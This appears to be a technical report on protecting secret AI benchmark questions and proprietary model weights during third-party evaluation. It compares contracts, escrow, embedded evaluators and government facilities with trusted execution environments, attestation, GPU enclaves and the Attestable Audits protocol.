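In Tier 4, by contrast, scores are higher on the problems OpenAI didn't have, which a leak can't explain. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't. The held-out problems may be easier. But if the two groups differ that much in difficulty, higher scores on the problems OpenAI had wouldn't be strong evidence of a leak.

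Epoch AI ran that GPT-5.2 Pro test by hand on the ChatGPT website after the API timed out. The held-out questions therefore reached OpenAI's servers, and their secrecy then depended on how OpenAI handled chat data.

One LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job adverts that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which gives a rough idea of the investment a leak would destroy. Secrecy probably made mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

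### Competitions on the host's machine

A competition can keep its questions secret from entrants by requiring them to submit their models. For the ARC Prize contest, entrants upload their software to Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks without internet access, so the software can't send the tasks out. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. The organisers used the semi-private tasks for the public standings during the contest and the fully private tasks for the final scores.

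This protects the questions much better than an API does, because the entrant never receives them and mainly gets back a score. But it exposes the model, because the host has the entrant's weights and code. ARC Prize also requires entrants to publish their solutions before they receive their official private scores. That suits a contest meant to encourage open research, but it rules out OpenAI, Google or Anthropic entering a proprietary model. Without internet access, nobody else can enter one by calling its API either.

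ARC Prize has a separate route for open-source systems that need more computing power. Its staff check the code for anything that logs the tasks or contacts an unknown service. They then swap the hidden tasks into the entrant's notebook and run it, often on rented machines under ARC Prize's accounts. A code audit is good at finding careless logging, but someone determined to leak a few tasks could probably hide the code that does it.

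A competition host could promise to keep entrants' weights secret instead of publishing them. The host would then hold both the weights and the hidden tests, making the competition an escrow arrangement.

### A neutral custodian

Under escrow, a third party receives the weights from the developer and the questions from the evaluator, runs the test and reports the score. Rajore and colleagues included this option in their TRUCE system and found that it took little computing. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took about 0.053 seconds per question. At that speed, a test of 5,153 questions takes about four and a half minutes. Sending the model and questions to the machine used about 25.5 gigabytes of data. Llama 2's weights are already public, so this trial put no secrets at risk.

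For a proprietary model, the hard part is the contract. It would need at least these terms:

| Term | What the parties must settle |
|---|---|
| Deposit | Which version of the weights and which questions go in, in what encrypted form, and who holds the keys |
| Conditions of use | Which test the custodian may run, how many times, and who receives the score |
| Deletion | When the custodian destroys the weights, questions, backups and logs, and who witnesses it |
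| Liability | What the custodian pays if a secret leaks, and who must prove where the leak began |
| Inspection | How each side can examine the machines and access records without seeing the other's secret |

Several of these are hard to enforce. A witness can watch someone wipe a disk but can't confirm that nobody copied it the day before. A custodian who promises to pay for a leak can pay only what its assets or insurance cover, which may be far less than the weights cost to produce. Inspection also adds a risk, because an inspector who can examine everything on the machine can read the other party's secret.

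*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards from other industries that a custodian could use. These include temporary accounts that disable themselves, logs of who opened which files, and a division of duties so that no one person controls the whole process. The parties could also automate part of the escrow with a key server that releases the decryption keys only to an enclave running approved software.

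No frontier developer has publicly accepted a human escrow of this kind. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Developers have reason to be reluctant, because thieves could also steal the weights from the custodian. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and the same chance of stealing them from the custodian. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, nearly double the risk without escrow.

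The custodian may be an easier target than a large AI company because it is likely to have a smaller security budget. If it serves five developers, one break-in could expose five models and the tests meant to check them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) counts nation-states among the likely attackers when evaluators work remotely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the Royal United Services Institute, lists seven security risks from outside evaluation, including outright theft, stolen login credentials, accidental exposure, and access that continues after it should have ended, all of which would apply to a custodian.

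### Evaluators inside the developer

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but thought it unfeasible. By late 2026, two developers had introduced something close to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

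OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. How much this restricts the evaluators depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets "confidential", which readers can't judge from the redacted report alone.

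These arrangements give evaluators much deeper access than an API does, while the developer keeps custody of the weights. They protect the test's secrecy less, because questions that an embedded evaluator runs on the developer's systems are exposed to those systems, as they are with an API, unless the two sides agree on some separation. The evaluator may be better able to notice a breach, though, if it can see the logs or training data where the questions would turn up.

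The developer takes on a different risk, because embedded staff learn things that no one can delete afterwards. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A non-disclosure agreement can stop METR's staff from repeating a secret, but they would still know which approach worked at the other company.

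### Government facilities for classified tests

Government evaluators already test many proprietary models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Most of the difficulties with API testing apply to these evaluators too, and classified test questions add another. The law restricts which people and machines may handle such questions, so an evaluator can't send them to an ordinary commercial server, even if the developer has agreed by contract to keep them secret.

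The developer can get around this in two ways. It can run the model in a facility approved for classified work, with cleared staff, and keep the weights under its own control. Or it can send the weights to a government facility, which makes the state the custodian of both secrets. Officials who leak classified questions risk prison, which is a stronger deterrent than damages. That threat protects only the questions, so the weights need a separate agreement covering the same matters as any other escrow. A developer may find it hard to enforce such an agreement against a government.

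The developer would also find it hard to notice a breach, since it could inspect the facility only through staff with security clearances. Charnock and colleagues mention personnel screening, escorts and incident reports as safeguards for physical access in other industries, and a classified facility would probably have all of them. Testing there requires clearances and dedicated machines, and it causes delay. The public may learn little from the test if the results are classified.

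### What counts as appropriate access in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. It lists "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes" as possibilities, without specifying what each would involve.

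Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. The first, which they equate with best practice and think might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, lets evaluators send prompts and read answers but gives them little information about the model. The second, which they consider the state of the art, adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities. The third and most innovative level gives evaluators comprehensive information and full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues would consider this level when a release decision depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools make such access safe.

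This is the researchers' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Time is also part of the problem. They found evaluation periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The levels measure what the evaluator can learn about the model, not what the developer can learn about the test. A developer could provide first-level access through an ordinary API and read every question. A higher level of access doesn't prevent this, and it gives the developer more secrets to protect by contract.

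### Whether contracts are enough

There is a good case for relying on contracts, which work with any model, need no special hardware, and can cover terms that are hard to encode in software, such as what an evaluator may publish. Other industries protect valuable secrets this way during audits, and Charnock and colleagues think similar safeguards could probably deal with most of the risks of giving evaluators more access.

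Developers also have reasons to keep their promises. Besiroglu argued that they benefit from uncontaminated tests because they need to know how good their own models are. A company that deliberately harvested test questions would need its employees to stay quiet. One LessWrong commenter put the odds at at least 2 to 1 that OpenAI would not take questions from its API logs, citing bad publicity, staff discomfort and internal privacy rules. An evaluator that catches a company cheating can refuse to test its next model, which may hurt the company more than a lawsuit would.

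These arguments are fairly convincing about deliberate cheating, as long as someone is likely to discover it. Suppose a developer gains G from using the questions, loses L if caught, and has a probability q of getting caught. The contract deters it only if

q × L > G.

If one breach in 50 is detected, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to deter breaches. The FrontierMath comparison suggests that the probability of detection, q, can be low, since even a 10-point advantage on the exposed problems was consistent with chance.

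Accidents are a bigger problem, because people can break the agreement without knowing it. An engineer might turn on logging to fix a fault, and the log might end up in a dataset that another team uses for training a year later. Rajore and colleagues point out that even a developer who wants to remove test questions from its data can find it hard to recognise them. The evaluator could supply a list of questions to filter out, but that would give the developer a permanent copy of the test.

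Zero data retention reduces this risk, because data that nobody stores can't enter a later training run. But the evaluator can't see whether the setting worked on every server. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider and still assumes that its semi-private tasks will gradually leak. It also replaces those tasks, which doesn't depend on anyone detecting a leak, but someone has to keep writing good new puzzles.

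## How an enclave hides data from the machine's operator

Every arrangement in the previous section lets someone read a secret and relies on them not to misuse it. An enclave is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading the secret, whether the operator is a cloud company, the developer or the evaluator.

The operator of an ordinary rented server can read almost anything on it. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide a machine into virtual machines for different customers, and whoever controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory. Encrypting files and network traffic doesn't prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt data before computing with it. While a model answers a test question, both the question and the model's weights are unencrypted in memory.

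Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That made them a poor fit for large models. The enclaves that AI companies use today protect an entire virtual machine, so ordinary software runs inside them with few changes. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

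### Keys inside the chip

The protection starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, with which it signs messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier who knows the manufacturer's own public key can therefore recognise a signature from any of its chips. Trask and colleagues point out that this fails if the secrets leak from a chip or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips.

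The chip encrypts memory with a different key, which it generates when an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A circuit in the processor encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it coming back. An operator who copies the memory or removes the memory chips gets only encrypted data, and no software on the machine can read the key. Software inside the enclave separately encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

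An operator can tamper with encrypted memory without being able to read it, for example by overwriting a block with an older copy to make the enclave repeat a step. The hardware therefore also controls who can write to each page of memory. AMD's chips keep a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page, recording who may write to that page. Ordinary software can't edit the table.

The operator can still switch the machine off. This would interrupt a test without revealing the questions or the weights.

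### Measuring the software

Memory encryption hides data from the operator but not from the software running inside the enclave. That software could send the test questions to the developer, so each party needs to know what the software is before sending in a secret.

The enclave identifies its software by hashing it, a process called measurement. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different value. When the enclave starts, it loads its software in layers: firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the programs that start and manage applications, and then the application. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it, because a malicious layer that was already running could supply a false hash of itself.

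A common way to record the whole sequence is to keep one running value and update it for each layer:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(layer)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every layer and on their order. If the operator swaps in a different operating system, every later value changes, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a substitute that brings the final value back to what it was.

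A launch measurement covers only what is present when the enclave launches. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem this caused when the company built its own system, which starts applications after the protected machine has launched. Two different applications on the same machine had identical attestations, so a rule based on the launch measurement alone would have let either one fetch the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate way to identify each application. An evaluation enclave that loads the model's code after launch needs a similar way to identify that code.

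### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the institute from the earlier example wants to send its 1,000 questions about cyberattacks into an enclave on a machine it doesn't control. The exchange goes as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, it generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory.
2. The institute picks a fresh random number n, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
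3. The processor puts the measurements m, the nonce n and the enclave's public key pk into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer's certificates vouch for.
4. The enclave sends the institute the report (m, n, pk), the signature and the certificates.
5. The institute checks them. If everything is in order, it encrypts the questions so that only the holder of the private key matching pk can read them.

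Each check blocks a different trick:

| What the institute checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to Intel or AMD, and the signature is valid | The operator invents a report on a computer with no enclave |
| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificates | The operator signs a false report with a key known to have leaked |
| The report contains the institute's own nonce | The operator replays an old report after changing the software |
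| The measurements match the expected values | The enclave runs a version that copies the questions |
| The chip's firmware is recent enough | The operator exploits a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed |
| The encryption key is the one in the report | The operator passes on a real enclave's report but receives the questions itself |

Without the last check, a valid report would show only that a suitable enclave existed somewhere, and the operator could relay that enclave's answers while presenting its own encryption key to the institute. The developer needs to run the same checks, with its own nonce, before sending the weights to the enclave.

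Trask and colleagues say that each party should verify the report for itself, without relying on a central service. Their Gemini evaluation did not fully achieve this, because it used Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. Other companies use an outside verifier. The AI company Cohere, for example, relies on Intel Trust Authority for its encrypted hosting product, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. That service is independent of Cohere but run by Intel, which may also have made the chip.

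### Turning a hash into knowledge of the software

If the developer tells the institute which hash to expect, a matching measurement proves only that the enclave is running the code the developer intended, which could include a hidden copying function. Publishing the source code helps, but the institute still has to confirm that this code produces the expected hash.

Compiling the same code again often produces a different hash, even when nobody has tampered with it, because ordinary build tools insert details such as the time and file locations. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. The institute can then read the source, build the software, and work out the expected measurement itself, or leave this to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough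 to expose a substitution, though this only works if somebody does rebuild the software.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, is the most detailed public design by a frontier developer. It explains why no party should control the build alone. If the developer builds the enclave's software, the person supplying the prompts can't rule out a function that reveals them, and if the cloud company builds it, the developer can't rule out one that reveals its weights. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the finished enclave. The build tools also have to be secure. In a 2016 security talk, researchers showed that some enclave build tools had been downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have inserted malicious code.

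If a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis software to compare the finished program with its source, or adopting a program that outsiders have already checked. The comparison is probably less reliable, since it might miss a small, well-hidden change.

In the Gemini evaluation, an evaluator also could not independently confirm that the enclave's operating system was built from the source code Google publishes. Google also publishes the system's expected measurements, so an evaluator could confirm that the enclave was running the published version. Outsiders have validated the build process, but each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it exactly.

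The processor's firmware, which runs below the operating system, is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because all customers get the same firmware, and its version affects the key that signs the report. An operator therefore can't quietly give one customer a weakened version, but this offers no protection against a dishonest manufacturer.

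Knowing exactly which software is running doesn't make it safe, either. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November 2026 attack on the AI provider NEAR AI that exploited a flaw in open-source code inside its enclaves.

### Releasing the key to the weights

A frontier model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a developer may want to start many enclaves without sending them each time. The developer can instead encrypt the weights once and control only the key. The encrypted file can then be stored in ordinary cloud storage, or even with the party the developer doesn't trust.

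Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the release in four steps:

1. A key management service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The enclave, which already has a copy of the encrypted weights, opens a secure connection to the service.
3. The enclave sends its attestation, which includes its temporary public key.
4. The service checks the attestation against the developer's policy. If it matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

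Anyone who intercepts the last message can't read it, because only that enclave can decrypt it. The policy can be strict. In Confidential AI's version, a customer who starts the approved program with different settings has the encrypted weights but doesn't get the key.

The program that loads the model can't contain the developer's secrets, because it isn't encrypted and other parties need to inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic loader that receives the architecture and weights in encrypted form. The same loader could serve many models, so outsiders wouldn't need to audit a new one for every release.

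The design treats the secrecy of the model and the secrecy of the prompts as separate options. A company could protect its weights in an enclave while the cloud provider decrypts every prompt before passing it in, which would not help an evaluator who needs to keep its questions secret. Two-sided secrecy requires both options, with the evaluator encrypting its questions so that they can be read only inside the enclave.

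The developer also has to decide where to keep the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's built-in service | Easy to use, and may already support enclaves | Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own machine | An attacker in the cloud account can't change the policy | The developer must build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
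| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously to keep the key |

The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. For those two, it calls for keys that the enclave generates and stores itself, which effectively requires the last option. RAND's report isn't entirely independent support for the design, because Irregular says its own chief executive co-wrote the report.

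Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. An offline key service should suit evaluations well, since a test usually needs the weights for a limited period that both sides can schedule.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for this kind of exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the processor's attestation and, where required, the GPU's, then releases the key only to the enclave that supplied them. The developer can withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers. The public demonstration is much weaker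 evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. An enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically cover the GPUs, and the operator could read data as it moves between the main processor and the GPUs.

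One option is to attach an ordinary GPU to the enclave and block all other software from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data still travels unencrypted between the enclave and the GPU. The stronger option is a confidential GPU, which has its own identity, attestation and encryption. Nvidia introduced the first commercial version with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

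Nvidia has published few details of how its system works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by studying an H100 and its driver software. Like a processor, each GPU has a unique key fused into it at manufacture. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the GPU's reports to Nvidia. A verifier inside the processor's enclave checks this chain and uses Nvidia's online service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. The verifier then compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with the values that Nvidia has published.

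The driver and the GPU also establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and purposes. To move weights onto the GPU, the enclave encrypts them with one of these keys and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can access. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The model's outputs return the same way. Counters on each channel stop an operator from resending old messages.

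The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but a firewall keeps the rest of the machine out of the protected region and away from most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register locations on an H100. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the protection off to 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. Nvidia hasn't published what all of these locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything important.

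### Why the connection is slow

The staging buffer is slow because the main processor has to do its share of the encryption in software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the buffer's speed on a server with eight B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology. Transfers to a GPU reached about 10 gigabytes a second. The software encrypts on only one processor core per GPU, and a core can encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes a second. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 the speed fell to 5.4 gigabytes a second. In a separate comparison, the encrypted connection transferred 3.5 gigabytes a second, against 51.6 without protection.

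A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Loading it would take 14 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second and 40 seconds at 3.5, compared with less than 3 seconds without protection. This matters little for an evaluation, since the weights are loaded once and then stay on the GPU, while prompts and answers are tiny. Protection also adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU. This delay is more persistent and adds up if the software sends hundreds of small instructions for every word, though better software can avoid most of it.

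A newer standard called TDISP would remove the staging buffer by letting an approved GPU access the enclave's memory directly, with hardware encrypting the connection. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for TDISP in February 2026, but that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers. In June, Asad and Grunseid reported that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

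### Many GPUs and many machines

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the protection has to cover the links between GPUs as well. How far it extends depends on the generation of hardware:

| Nvidia system | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard mode | 1 | None |
| H100 or H200, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| HGX B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
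| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Covered by the protection, according to Nvidia |

NVIDIA left out encryption between GPUs on Hopper to improve performance, though the attestation covers the switches that connect them. Someone with physical access who could tap those links might read parts of the computation. This may be acceptable to an evaluator worried about an engineer with remote access, but a developer worried about state-sponsored thieves would probably want Blackwell, which encrypts these links, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains. In transfer tests between four Blackwell B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10% to 18%.

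NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* says that its software for confidential containers requires all the GPUs on a machine to belong to the same protected virtual machine. An evaluator who needs two GPUs on an eight-GPU server therefore can't leave the other six to another customer.

Eight B200s together have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory. At one byte per weight, they can hold fewer than 1.5 trillion weights, and the model also needs some of that memory to process prompts. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need more than one machine.

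Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is designed to protect a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. Nvidia announced it in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin selling it in the second half of the year. One rack would probably be enough for most models, but the public evidence about the system so far comes mainly from Nvidia, whereas outsiders have tested the eight-GPU systems.

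Connecting separate machines is harder. In ordinary data centres, a network card can read directly from a GPU's memory, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. Data has to travel from the first GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the second machine's processor, and then to the second GPU, passing through the slow encrypted connection at both ends. They didn't measure how much this would slow a model. The parties would also need to check an attestation from every machine, and the enclaves would have to check one another before exchanging data.

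Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as the next step for double-blind evaluation. Until then, a developer could compress a model that is too large for one machine by storing each weight with fewer bits. But if customers use the uncompressed model, the evaluator would be testing a slightly different one.

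## The evaluation protocol inside the enclave, step by step

An enclave protects a customer from the company that operates the machine. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator are both customers, and they also need protection from each other. Both send their secrets into the same enclave, where the program has to read them. A valid attestation identifies that program but doesn't prevent it from revealing one side's secret to the other.

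Trask and colleagues use the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, to show how to close this gap. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. One of them starts an enclave running an open-source program that accepts a balance from each, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. They both read the program, check that the attestation matches it, and only then send their balances.

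The core of the program is one line:

result = "A" if a > b, and "B" otherwise.

Anyone who reads the program's code can see that only the result leaves the enclave. The shutdown prevents A from entering one invented balance after another, which would reveal any fortune under $8 million to the nearest dollar within 23 comparisons.

An evaluation can follow the same pattern if both sides agree on the code. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions and labels, and an open program computes the accuracy and releases it. Each side can read the program to confirm that it releases nothing else.

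### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, developed this idea into a full protocol. The evaluator, whom they call the auditor, first agrees on the test with a regulator. Write M for the model, AC for the audit code that asks and grades the questions, and AD for the audit data, meaning the questions and labels. An audit then goes as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a fresh pair of keys.
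2. It publishes an attestation that contains its measurements and the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, uses the public key to set up a secret key with the enclave, and uploads M encrypted with that secret key.
4. The evaluator does the same with a different secret key and uploads AC and AD.
5. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs AC on M in a sandbox, a restricted environment within the enclave.
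6. AC produces one aggregate result, R, such as the accuracy.
7. The enclave hashes M, and hashes AC and AD together. The hardware signs a record that binds these hashes to R.
8. The enclave publishes R and the signed record in a transparency log, then shuts down.

The two sides use different secret keys, so neither can read the other's upload, even after intercepting it. The enclave runs code that only one side has seen, so it needs the sandbox. Without the sandbox, AC could tamper with the part of the enclave that computes the hashes and obtain a signature on a false record.

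The signed record shows the public that a model with a certain hash got result R on a test with a certain hash, without revealing the questions. If someone disputes the result, the evaluator can give AC and AD to a court, which can hash them and check the hashes against the record.

The published algorithm has an easily fixed slip at step 7. According to the paper's text, the record covers R, but in the algorithm the hardware signs only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes R beside them. An engineer who followed the algorithm literally would leave the score unsigned, and whoever controlled the network could change it, for example from 60% to 90%. Schnabl and colleagues also say they left out regular key replacement and protection against replayed messages, both of which a real system would need.

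A more serious problem is that a dishonest evaluator could write audit code (AC) that returns part of the weights instead of a score. The developer never sees AC, which the evaluator shares only with the regulator. The sandbox can stop AC from contacting the outside world, but the enclave itself publishes R, and the algorithm sets no limit on R's length. The developer would want the enclave to reject anything except, say, a number between 0 and 100.

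### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without readers being able to notice. Such logs usually rely on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the same structure to cover several parties' results with one hardware signature, and give an example with four entries. If L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D are the hashes of the entries, then

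root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D)).

To prove that entry C is on the list, the operator supplies L_D and H(L_A, L_B). Anyone can combine these with L_C and check that the result equals the published root. For a list of a million entries, the proof takes only 20 hashes. If the operator changes an old entry, the root no longer matches the one readers saved earlier. Readers have to compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people.

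A log makes it harder to hide a bad result. Without one, a developer could collect ten signed records and show customers only the best. In Attestable Audits, the enclave publishes the result, but its messages pass through the machine's operator, who can block them. An operator working for the developer could discard a low score and run the audit again. The enclave could guard against this by logging the hashes of the model and the test before each run starts, so that a developer who tried 27 variants would leave 27 entries and any missing result would be noticeable.

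### Checking that a reply comes from the audited model

A published score is of little use to customers if the developer sells them a different model. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a protocol for everyday use. A new enclave downloads the audit record from the log and includes that record in its attestation. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. A user who has checked the attestation sends an encrypted prompt p and gets a reply x, along with a signed record that covers the model's hash, p, x and R. If the reply is harmful, the user can take the signed record to a regulator as evidence that a model with the published score produced it.

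This works only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves too, which is a much bigger commitment than using one for a test. Schnabl and colleagues also want a freshly started enclave for each user session, so no trace of earlier prompts remains. Copying their small model into an enclave took up to two minutes, so a real service would have to keep spare enclaves ready.

Signing every reply should add very little to the running time. In one of Duddu and He's tasks, measuring and signing each computation with the hardware's own key added between 0.07% and 0.13%. They cut this added time to about a twenty-fourth by having the hardware certify a second key inside the enclave once, then using that key to sign everything else.

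When a model is too large for the enclave that runs the audit, Schnabl and colleagues have another enclave compress the weights and sign a record linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. They say the developer can then deploy the original and convince others that the audit of the compressed version is a valid approximation. But the record proves only that the compressed model came from the original, not how similarly the two behave.

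### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU and require the parties to trust Amazon as both hardware vendor and machine operator. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke toxic replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave on two ordinary CPU set-ups and one GPU.

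| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure compares the ordinary 4-core CPU with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7). By the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

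Encryption accounts for little of this. With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the ordinary CPU. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice as large, half of which stayed outside the enclave. The rest of the difference comes from using CPUs instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs could bring the overhead down to about fivefold. Their estimate may be pessimistic, since Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model inside an enclave adds less than 7% overhead.

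Suppose the institute's 1,000 questions about cyberattacks need answers of 100 tokens each. The test would cost $5.80 and take 15 hours on the prototype, compared with 12 cents and about 8 minutes on the GPU. The extra cost is small, but the time would matter if the model reasoned at length before answering. At 5,000 tokens per question, the enclave would need about a month.

The three CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model, and their accuracies differ by no more than chance would explain, since the standard error with 500 questions is about 2.2 percentage points. The results therefore show no sign that the enclave changed the answers. The 16-bit model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the compressed model in the enclave, which is a large gap when the enclave result is supposed to stand in for the original model's. Compression may not explain all of it, because the GPU run also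 used a different context size.

### When both sides also hide their code

In the millionaires example, both sides could read the whole program. In a real evaluation, the developer's inference code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code so that nobody can tune a model to it. Each side would then have to approve code that it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues suggest handling this with mock assets, joint approval and limits on what hidden code can do.

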